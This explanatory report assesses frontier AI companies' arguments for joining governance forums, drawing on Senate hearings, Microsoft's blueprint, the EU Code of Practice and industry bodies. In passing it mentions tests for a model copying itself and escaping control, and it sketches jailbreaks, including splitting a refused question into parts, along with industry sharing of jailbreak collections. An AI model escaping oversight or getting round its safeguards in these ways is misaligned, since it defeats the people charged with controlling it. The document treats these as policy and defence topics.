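# Frontier AI companies' case for industry participation in AI governance forums

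## What the companies ask for, and in which forums

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop them, called frontier companies, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Legislators, regulators and diplomats are writing rules for these models, and the companies say they should take part. They want a place in governance forums, which means any setting where people discuss, draft or agree on rules or standards for AI, from a parliamentary hearing to an international summit.

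The companies made their case over about eight years, beginning with the Partnership on AI, which its founders announced on 28 September 2016 (DeepMind, 2016). Most of the rest dates from 2023: the Senate testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 16 May; OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) on 22 May; the Microsoft blueprint that Smith (2023) introduced in *Governing AI* on 25 May; and the launch of the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July. The UK government (2024) published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, during a summit in Seoul.

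The rules the companies ask for have changed. In 2023 Altman urged Congress to create an agency that would license and audit AI models; two years later he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Industry figures also disagreed about the role of government. Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai are now begging governments*, reported that Pichai, Google's chief executive, wanted governments, experts, academics and the public in the discussion, while Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, preferred "an agreement among the key players". Whether companies should have a place in the forums is a separate question from what they ask for there, since a company may have good grounds to be heard and still ask for a bad rule.

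### Four kinds of forum

In a legislative hearing, legislators choose the witnesses, question them in public and make the decision. Altman appeared before a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), also contains letters from the engineers' association IEEE-USA, the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the AI company Stability AI and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. Written comment on proposed regulations works similarly. US federal agencies generally have to invite comments from anyone and consider them before issuing a final rule (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026).

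At an intergovernmental summit, states negotiate and sign the agreements. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day. No company is a party to either text, but the UK government announced that sixteen companies had agreed to their own commitments at the same summit. The ministers also planned to work with the private sector, civil society and academia on thresholds, meaning levels of capability, risk or computing power at which stricter duties begin. Helping to set a threshold gives companies a larger role than answering questions at a hearing, because they are shaping the content of a future rule.

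Some governance forums are nonprofits with both companies and other organisations on their boards. They can recommend practices but cannot make law. One example is the Partnership on AI. Researchers from six large technology companies led its founding, and six not-for-profit board members joined in 2017, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Company dues and foundation grants pay for its work.

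An industry body has only companies as members, and those companies fund and oversee it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one such body, the Frontier Model Forum. It admits only organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). Outsiders may sit on an advisory board, but the members make the decisions, which do not bind non-members.

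Many of these arrangements draw on the idea of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, civil society and academics help make rules alongside governments. Its best-known formulation comes from internet policy. In 2005 the Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG), which grew out of a United Nations summit on the information society, defined internet governance as governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", developing and applying shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes. CENTR, an association of European internet domain registries, says this is probably the most cited definition and notes that a review of the summit process reaffirmed it in 2025.

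The alternative is for states alone to make the rules, through statutes and treaties. Companies can then lobby officials, but they have no recognised part in the proceedings. The 2005 definition gives them a part but doesn't specify what it is. The WGIG added that each group's interests, roles and participation would differ from issue to issue and sometimes overlap. A company that appeals to the multistakeholder model therefore shows, at most, that it should have some part in the process.

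It is also unclear how far this governance model applies to frontier AI. The working group credited the internet's success partly to its open and decentralised architecture, which let many organisations understand and run pieces of it. A handful of companies build frontier AI models, and they keep much of what they know about them private.

### Three roles, and one invented rule

A company in a governance forum can give evidence, help draft rules, or decide and enforce them. People who argue for "industry participation" often don't say which of these they mean.

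Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that no company may release a model before testing whether it would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. An imaginary company, Northlight, has run such tests for two years. It has learned that a model that refuses a direct question will sometimes answer it when it is split into smaller questions, and that a serious test takes six weeks. Northlight should testify, because legislators who never hear this will probably write a worse rule.

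The legislators then ask Northlight for wording. Its draft covers any "release to the public", which leaves out models that the company uses only internally. Whether or not the omission is deliberate, someone outside Northlight has to know enough to notice it. The case for letting the company write the draft therefore also depends on its reviewers having that knowledge.

Suppose the final rule lets each company certify its own models, and Northlight's tests come back ambiguous a week before an expensive launch. Northlight still has the qualities that made it a good witness, including knowing more about this model than anyone else, but that knowledge is no evidence that it would call off the launch. Tests also can't determine how much danger the public should bear. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) makes the general point that many of the choices in regulating AI are "deeply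 value-laden" and not technocratic. It therefore proposes that governments set the priorities, and that market forces and industry research supply the technical methods for meeting them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for private enforcement partly on the ground that a central government regulator would be exposed to pressure from the AI industry and from a far greater number of other special interests. This argument relies on the weaknesses of governments rather than the expertise of companies, so Northlight could not reach the same conclusion by pointing to two years of testing.

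### Information asymmetry and regulatory capture

Information asymmetry is the gap between what a developer knows about its models and what a regulator or the public can find out. Northlight has its test results, including those for unreleased versions, and can run new experiments on the model whenever a question comes up. A regulator has only what the company publishes, what the law compels the company to hand over and what outside testers discover. The gap concerns facts about the models and gives a company no special insight into what the public wants.

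The companies' case and the main worry about it both start from this gap. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), concentrated industries tend to shift regulation toward their own preferences because they have more resources, and more at stake, than a diffuse public. The tendency is stronger where innovation is rapid, information is asymmetric and resources are concentrated, as they are in AI.

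The name for the feared result is regulatory capture: a regulator or rule serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give a stricter definition. On their account capture occurs when regulation, as written or as applied, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They ask three things of anyone who alleges it:

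- an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will exclude some real cases, but they think overdiagnosis is the more common error.

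Ordinary lobbying does not count as capture, because lobbying is an attempt and capture is an outcome. If Northlight presses for an exemption for internal models and the legislature refuses, no capture has occurred. A rule that benefits both the company and the public does not count either. Suppose the law requires a good test that Northlight already runs. Northlight saves money and its rivals have to catch up, but policy has not moved away from the public interest. It would count as capture if Northlight knowingly persuaded the regulator, year after year, to accept a test that misses the dangerous cases.

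Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces a rule's benefit but still leaves the public better off than with no rule, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. So evidence of capture is not by itself a reason to deregulate.

The public interest is the hardest part to apply to AI. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring it by the statutes that elected bodies have passed. That helps little where a legislature has yet to pass a law on frontier AI and the dispute is over what the law should be. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, met the same difficulty in 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of them then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Experts in 15 of the interviews named preventing harm as a goal of regulation,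 but the interviews produced 14 distinct goals in all, and some of these, such as innovation and security, can conflict.

Wei and colleagues define capture somewhat more loosely, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence through particular mechanisms. They maintain that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. Most of their interviewees feared weak rules or none, contrary to the common picture of capture, in which large firms seek heavy regulation, such as licensing, to keep out newcomers. In early 2024, most did not believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

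Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searching news coverage of major AI events for methods of influence and identifying 27 patterns of "corporate capture". The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* explains corporate capture as the process by which rules and public institutions gradually come to serve companies. The list of patterns is useful for knowing what to look for, but it is not a count of captured rules in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because a company can use a method of influence and fail.

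Companies are suspected of "information capture", which means gaining control over a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal dockets related to AI, and found little support for the idea that comments alone have this effect. Businesses cited less than most other kinds of commenter; in comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. These findings are reassuring about information capture but less so about expertise, because companies that claim to bring facts to the forum brought fewer documented ones. However, counting citations misses unpublished first-hand knowledge. It also misses lobbying, testimony and the press, where Tran and colleagues think industry has an enormous advantage.

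### The case as three arguments

The companies' documents combine several arguments. These are easier to assess separately, because a reader can accept one and reject the others. The premises below include some that the conclusions depend on but the companies tend not to state.

The argument from expertise:

1. Good rules for frontier AI depend on facts about the models that developers know and rule-makers do not.
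2. When companies take part in governance forums, they convey those facts to the rule-makers.
3. Rule-makers can contain the bias that comes with the facts.
4. Therefore companies should take part in the forums.

Premises 1 and 3 are in tension. The less policymakers know independently, the more they need the companies and the less able they are to check what the companies tell them. A policy expert whom Confino (2023) interviewed for Fortune put the burden of preventing undue influence on policymakers, not companies. That is reasonable if policymakers can tell a slanted account from a fair one.

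The argument for cooperation among competitors:

1. Some risks from frontier AI are manageable only if competing developers share information and safety practices.
2. Competitors will share too little without a forum for the purpose.
3. They can use such a forum without weakening competition or shutting out others at the public's expense.
4. Therefore companies should have forums in which they cooperate.

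If this argument succeeds, it supports an industry body or a nonprofit with companies on its board. It does not show that those companies should help draft a statute. Schmidt's agreement among key players would need still more justification, because he proposed it in preference to early government regulation, which would leave the decisions to the companies.

The argument from timing, for commitments ahead of law:

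1. Frontier AI develops faster than legislatures can make law.
2. Companies can bind themselves sooner, through voluntary commitments: public promises that no law obliges them to make or keep.
3. They will keep those promises even when doing so is costly.
4. The promises will prepare the way for law and not take its place.
5. Therefore companies should make commitments now, and governments should welcome them.

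Hadfield and Clark call the lag in the first premise the "pacing" problem and regard it as common to every new technology. The argument requires more trust than the other two do, because until there is a law, the company that makes the promise also interprets it and judges whether it has complied. Northlight had that role when it certified its own model. Premises 3 and 4 are predictions about how companies will behave in that position, and technical expertise cannot establish them.

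## The argument from expertise

In May 2023, Altman of OpenAI and Smith of Microsoft each told US policymakers what rules they thought frontier AI needed and offered technical help in writing them. Both proposals are specific enough to show where a government would depend on a company's knowledge and where the company's own interests are involved.

### What Altman proposed in 2023

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". Companies would test those models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Because the technology changes quickly, he wanted a broad range of experts and organisations to help write and update the safety standards through "multi-stakeholder processes". He did not say who would choose the experts or whether the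 government could overrule them.

Altman was more concrete in the hearing, where Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to propose two or three rules. Altman proposed an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". He wanted lighter rules for startups, independent researchers and open-source developers, but not a complete exemption, since a smaller model can still cause great harm.

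Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman replied. When Kennedy asked if other people would be qualified, Altman offered to recommend some. The rush transcript published that day by Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, runs the offer into Kennedy's lines, but the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows that Altman made it. He was answering a direct question, so this is weak evidence that he wanted to pick the regulator. But a company that proposes an agency, supplies its list of tests and offers to recommend its staff is doing much more than giving evidence.

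IBM took a different view. Its chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and rely on existing agencies. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked if there should be a new agency for AI, she said, "I don't think so." Senator Cory Booker later got her to agree that she could imagine a need for a specialised one, so her opposition was softer than her answer to Graham suggests. Even so, two companies with long experience of AI gave the Senate different advice about who should regulate it, which shows that technical knowledge had not settled the question.

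The senators also asked Altman about subjects well outside his expertise. He told Graham that military uses were very far out of his area of expertise, and said the same to Senator Jon Ossoff about privacy law. Ossoff replied, "I'd still like you to weigh in," and Altman did. The argument from expertise does not support that part of his testimony.

### Microsoft's blueprint and its three layers

Smith endorsed Altman's call for licensing and set it within a larger plan of five points:

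1. Build on safety frameworks that governments have already written, above all the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency, NIST.
2. Require "safety brakes" in AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, so that people can stop them.
3. Give different legal duties to the companies that control different layers of the technology.
4. Promote transparency, and give academics and nonprofits access to computing resources.
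5. Use public-private partnerships to deal with AI's effects on society.

The third point contains most of the new regulation. Smith reasoned that a bank using AI to assess mortgages, the developer of the underlying model and the owner of the datacentre control different things, so the law should impose different requirements on each. Microsoft had products in all three layers.

| Layer | Main duties Smith proposed | What Microsoft sold or ran in 2023 |
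|---|---|---|
| Applications | Obey existing law, for example on discrimination in lending | Bing Chat, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Models | Obtain a licence; notify the regulator of large training runs; assess risks; test before release and monitor afterwards | Access to OpenAI's GPT-4 through the Azure OpenAI Service |
| Infrastructure | Obtain a datacentre licence; meet security standards; in sensitive cases, verify who is using the model | Azure datacentres, including the Iowa supercomputer it built for OpenAI |

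Microsoft had products in every layer, so it understood well how the layers fit together, but it also had a commercial interest in every part of the proposal. Smith anticipated part of this concern, writing that a licensed datacentre need not belong to a large cloud provider "such as Microsoft" and that infrastructure operators could qualify in their own right. But Microsoft already had the datacentres and the compliance staff, while a newcomer would have to pay for both.

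Smith also promised to help governments define the threshold for a licence and the requirements for getting one, and to help them enforce the system. Defining the rules is drafting work, while enforcing them comes close to the regulator's own job.

Later versions kept the five points but changed the proposed legal measures. *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith's version for Europe, tied them to the EU's AI Act, then in its final negotiations. He still wanted obligations for powerful models and licensed datacentres for critical infrastructure, but he now proposed licensing the models themselves as part of a voluntary code among the G7 countries. On procurement, the American version would have suppliers of critical AI systems to the government attest to their own compliance with the NIST framework, whereas the European one would let the authorities require third-party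 audits. The version for Japan, from later in 2023, placed the same points within the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and put more weight on consulting people from many countries and sectors. The European and Japanese versions both asked for international arrangements under which a system certified as safe in one country would qualify in others, which would save global suppliers a lot of money.

Some of this is ordinary tailoring to local law. But the models were the same in the United States and the European Union, so there is no technical reason why a supplier should vouch for itself in one and face an outside auditor in the other.

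### Where to draw the line: an illustration

The easiest way to decide which models need a licence is to count the arithmetic operations used to train them, known as compute. The main technical difficulty is that a compute threshold may go out of date. Altman told Ossoff that any such figure would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms. Smith also thought a compute threshold unlikely to last, and proposed starting with one and soon replacing it with one based on capabilities. Altman preferred capabilities too, and suggested two that might trigger a licence: manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour, and helping to create novel biological agents.

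Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A law requires a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the compute needed to reach a given capability halves each year. After *t* years, a developer can match the first licensed models with 10²⁵ ÷ 2ᵗ operations:

- after one year, 5 × 10²⁴;
- after two years, 2.5 × 10²⁴;
- after three years, 1.25 × 10²⁴.

By the third year, a model as capable as those the law first covered needs an eighth of the compute, so the law no longer covers it, even though it is no safer.

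The regulator could lower the line every year, but only if it knew how fast the requirement was falling. Suppose it expects the requirement to halve yearly and sets the line at 1.25 × 10²⁴ in year three. If the true halving time is two years, the right line is about 3.5 × 10²⁴, and the regulator is licensing weaker models that the legislature meant to leave alone. If the true halving time is six months, the right line is about 1.6 × 10²³, and the regulator misses capable models that used up to eight times that amount.

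To correct the threshold, the regulator needs to know how much compute developers used in recent training runs, including those for unreleased models, and how the resulting models scored on the same dangerous-capability tests that the first licensed models took. It also needs to know about techniques that raise capability without adding much training compute, such as letting a model work longer on each question. Outsiders can estimate some of this from published models, but a frontier company usually knows sooner because it compares new training methods with old ones before choosing between them.

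Every way of setting the threshold for a licence benefits some companies. A fixed compute threshold suits developers with the most efficient methods, who can build capable models below it. A threshold that falls over time brings in smaller developers, which helps large ones because a licence costs small developers a larger share of their budget. A capability threshold tracks the danger better, but it favours companies that already run the tests, and it gives companies that want to avoid a licence a reason to test less thoroughly. If the law also requires licensed datacentres, their existing owners benefit.

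A company can give the regulator an accurate figure and still recommend the threshold that suits the company. The regulator would benefit from asking a competitor with the opposite interest the same question, and from having the power to inspect training records.

### Do the companies bring the facts?

The illustration supports the argument's first premise, that good rules depend on facts developers have and rule-makers lack. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the third witness in 2023, gave a real example when he said that GPT-4's effects on people's opinions would depend on its training data, which outsiders did not know. But some of the facts a regulator wants are still unknown, even to developers. Smith acknowledged that developers sometimes discovered the outer bounds of a model's capabilities only through controlled releases to users.

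The second premise is that companies share what they know when they take part, and sometimes they do. Altman told Senator Josh Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. This was useful information that few people outside the company could have had, but no one in the room could check it.

A government can also get facts without giving companies any say over the rules. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine models before wide release, and an enforcement body that could inspect systems and data and run its own tests. Altman's independent audits would provide some of the same information. The regulator's need for facts is therefore at least as good an argument for compulsory disclosure as for company participation. Participation adds explanation. An engineer who has run a test many times can tell someone drafting a rule that a model passes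 the test for the wrong reason, or that a definition will be useless within a year. A disclosure form is unlikely to reveal either problem.

### Can governments contain the bias?

The third premise, that rule-makers can contain the bias in the facts companies give them, is the hardest to defend. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them".

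Blumenthal's remark can be read as a reason to bring the companies in or as a reason to hire scientists first. He was calling for resources, so the second reading is closer to what he meant. Microsoft also wrote in its blueprint that agencies would need more AI experts, funding and staff. A government that took this advice could make better use of what companies told it, and would need their help less.

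When Senator Peter Welch asked about the risks of an agency, Altman said it might slow American industry and let China move faster, or impose a burden that OpenAI could bear but a smaller company could not. He proposed addressing the second risk by putting the regulatory pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. Marcus then added the risk of regulatory capture, in which rules look like action but change little and keep "the little players" out.

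Altman's remedy of exempting small developers addresses only part of this. It removes a barrier to entry but doesn't prevent a rule that applies only to the leaders and requires little of them. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none.

Hawley doubted that any agency would stay independent, saying that over the past hundred years agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed instead letting people who had been harmed sue the companies and bring their evidence to court. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but pointed out that litigation can take a decade or more. It also starts after the harm, so it is a poor defence against the biological risks Altman had mentioned.

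Mark Fagan of Harvard's Kennedy School, the expert who told Confino that policymakers bear the burden of preventing undue influence, expected that regulators would always know less than developers. He said regulators' advantage is that they make the rules. That power is a weak safeguard if officials have heard only one account of the facts.

Influence can also work without any false or slanted fact. In the study by Wei and colleagues, whose 17 interviews date from before the political changes of 2025, experts named these channels of industry influence most often:

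- agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews;
- advocacy, in 13;
- academic capture, or influence over researchers, in 10;
- information management, or control over what policymakers learn, in nine;
- cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to prestigious companies, in seven;
- media capture, also in seven.

These counts measure what experts worried about, not how often each channel worked. The order is still informative. A regulator with excellent scientists could check every number a company submitted but still spend its time on the problems the company preferred to discuss.

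### The same witness two years later

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, this time with Smith, for a hearing about competition with China. In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, Goldman (2025) found the senators largely friendly and deferential. Altman had mentioned AI safety dozens of times in 2023, but Goldman noted that it was absent from his 2025 testimony. He asked for more chips, data, energy and supercomputers, and for regulation that would not slow American companies down. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi quoted the analyst Peter Wildeford, who said that the discussion had shifted from mainly reining AI in during 2023 to building it out in 2025, and that Altman had switched his position.

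Altman's position had some continuity, since he had already named the danger of slowing American industry in 2023, and a witness at a hearing about China will naturally talk about China. People may also change their minds for good reasons. But this change is awkward for the argument from expertise because of the reason Altman originally gave for licensing. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that it was meant for later systems, as companies moved towards artificial general intelligence, and not for the models of 2023. By 2025 the models were more capable, so on his own earlier reasoning the case for a licence had become stronger. The more obvious changes were in Washington and in OpenAI's business. A legislator who had adopted the 2023 proposal because an expert recommended it would have had to work out whether new knowledge or just different interests had led the expert to change position.

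AI companies and their investors were also spending money to influence who would write the rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign network that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards.

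### Drafting the EU Code of Practice

The European Union tried to use the companies' knowledge without letting them write its code of practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the illustration. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code, and about a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code followed in July 2025.

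Model developers could attend dedicated workshops with the experts drafting the code, in addition to the general meetings and written comments open to other participants. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave large technology companies a structural advantage. The Commission justified the separate workshops on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to developers. That is a fair reason to ask developers whether a measure is workable, but a weaker one for hearing them separately on which risks the code should cover, since the people exposed to those risks have at least as much to say on that question.

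Earlier drafts of the code required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for optional consideration, and civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament objected. The final code requires developers to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

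This sequence is compatible with industry influence but falls short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. A change that companies welcomed may have had other causes, and the final text restored some of what the third draft had removed. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code.

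## The argument for cooperation among competitors

The case for cooperation is that competing developers need a forum where they can warn each other about dangerous flaws, and that they will mostly keep quiet without one. Rivals' models may share the same flaw, so the danger can remain even if a company tells a regulator everything it knows about its own models.

### One flaw, several companies

Suppose Northlight, the imaginary company from the earlier examples, discovers a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Northlight fixes its own model, then tries the technique on two competitors' models, and it works on both. Anyone who wants the dangerous help can still get it by switching to a competitor.

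Northlight has several reasons not to warn its competitors about the jailbreak. Its engineers would have to write up the technique and answer the competitors' questions. The warning would show that Northlight's own model had the flaw, and explaining the fix might reveal how its safeguards work. Whenever engineers from rival companies discuss unreleased products, its lawyers will worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Northlight could publish the jailbreak instead, but then attackers would learn about it too.

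In a hypothetical example, six companies each find one such flaw a year. The finder loses 2 units by warning the others, and each company that receives the warning saves 1 unit.

- If nobody shares, nobody gains.
- If everyone shares, each company pays 2 and receives five warnings, for a net gain of 3.
- If one company stays silent while the other five share, it pays nothing and gains 5.

All six companies do better when everyone shares warnings than when nobody does, but each does best by receiving warnings without sharing its own. A shared body can make sharing less burdensome with standard legal terms and a secure channel, but that is not enough. Even if sharing a warning reduced a company's benefit by only 0.5 units, the company would get 4.5 units by sharing and 5 by staying silent. Members also need to see who contributes and be able to cut off those who don't.

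Companies that count only their own gains and losses leave out the people a misused model would hurt, so they will share less information than the public needs. Governments therefore have reason to want a forum where companies share information, but also to avoid relying on it alone.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI aimed to do more than pass on warnings. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote that AI's potential depended on public engagement, transparency and ethical discussion as well as algorithms. He wanted to break down barriers between the companies' AI teams and help people in other fields assess the teams' work. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported that the group did not intend to lobby. Parloff thought the partnership was at least partly an attempt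 to defuse public fears.

AFP's *Apple joins group devoted to keeping AI nice* (2017) listed Dario Amodei among the outside directors who joined the Partnership on AI's board that year. At the time he worked at OpenAI, which the Partnership counted as a nonprofit partner, and he now runs Anthropic. The board had equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors, but the nonprofit directors could still include people who worked for AI developers.

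The bylaws still require equal numbers. According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide the findings of individual projects, and companies cannot earmark their main contributions for particular programmes.

These rules protect the staff's research from the companies but do not oblige a company to act on it. That was the main complaint of Access Now, a digital rights group that resigned in 2020 after about a year as a member. It saw "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and did not find that the Partnership had changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership's work could not be reconciled with that position.

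Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had done only two years of programme work. She pointed to "incremental choices" by corporate members, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a challenge to detect deepfakes, but declined to name the companies in some of her other examples. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

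Lyons had a fair point about time but little evidence for it. The dispute over facial recognition was a different problem, because Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology and other members campaigned against it. A body that sought consensus was always likely to take no position. Adding more nonprofit members would not have fixed this, since nonprofit, civic and human rights groups already made up over half of the membership.

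The Partnership on AI now has more than 140 member organisations in 17 countries. Its 2025 list of partners includes the American Civil Liberties Union but not Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation or Human Rights Watch, all of which were members in 2020. In 2026 the BBC's director of research and development succeeded an Apple executive as chair of the board.

The Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* lists many outputs, including a database of more than 1,000 reported AI failures and a framework for labelling and handling synthetic media. Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, reported in 2024 on how they had applied the framework. In 2022, Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on the treatment of data workers. These examples came after Access Now resigned and count against the view that the Partnership never changes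 what companies do, although the Partnership chose them itself. It now plans an annual report on whether organisations' actions produce real results.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's four founding companies wanted a narrower group. Under their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), members had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The founders aimed to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

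The figures for the two bodies below come from the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies, nonprofits, universities, media organisations | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Board | Equal numbers from companies and nonprofits | One employee of each member company |
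| Funding | 53% corporate, 47% philanthropic in 2025 | Member fees; operating revenue of $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025 |
| Best suited to | Practices that affect many groups | Technical secrets that only developers can act on |

Northlight would take its jailbreak to the Forum, because telling 140 organisations would be close to publishing it, and few of them could repair a model. But the Forum's small membership has drawbacks. A jailbreak may also work on models from companies outside the Forum, and the people a misused model would harm have no seat on the board.

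When the founders announced the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", and in 2024 the Forum still expected to have one that would include academia and civil society. By September 2026 the Forum said it was governed by an executive director and a board of member representatives, and it mentioned no advisory board. This does not prove that the advisory board never met or that the companies decided against having one. Outside experts also attend some of the Forum's working groups, including its meetings on biosafety, but attending gives them no formal role in setting the Forum's priorities.

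### What the Forum has produced

By September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The reports cover how to test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards, have outside assessors check a company's work, and manage advanced cyber risks. Anyone can read them, so they help smaller developers and regulators too.

The AI Safety Fund, which the founding companies and several philanthropies paid for, awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and over $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over when Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, so an industry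 body now manages a fund whose purposes include independent evaluation of its members' models.

The information-sharing agreement of March 2025 comes closest to solving Northlight's problem. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all the members signed it, and it covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
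- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them;
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. So competitors do not always need a formal agreement to warn each other about things they are willing to publish, and the agreement matters most for information they would otherwise keep secret.

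In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them improve their models, but it gave no counts. An outsider cannot tell whether six companies shared information regularly or two supplied most of it. The Forum could publish the number of warnings, the number of members that sent them and how long repairs typically took without revealing any jailbreaks.

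More recently, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks by what they unlock, how widely they work across dangerous tasks, and how easy they are to find and use. A shared scale would help Northlight's competitors decide which warnings to deal with first. The Forum invited public comments until 21 December 2026 and still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

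### Influence without lobbying

The Forum says it does not lobby, but it has filed five public comments with US agencies, and its executive director testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

Both statements can be true because of how US law defines lobbying. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, which makes lobbyists register, does not count testimony to a congressional committee or written comments in a public proceeding as lobbying contacts. Asking an official privately for the same change would usually count. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the tax category for trade associations. The law allows it to lobby, but its own policy is not to. The Partnership on AI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so the law limits how much it can lobby.

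The legal definition does not settle how much influence the Forum has. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told the subcommittee that he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures, but then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information-sharing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels" and give clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law. The Forum runs one of the existing channels. His advice may be sound, since a new institution takes years to earn trust, but it was policy advice and it favoured his organisation.

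The Forum's members also lobby for themselves. In 2024, Meta alone reported spending about $24 million on US federal lobbying on all subjects, not just AI, about twelve times the Forum's revenue that year. The companies' own disclosures are a better source on how they influence legislation than the Forum's budget.

### Who hears about an incident

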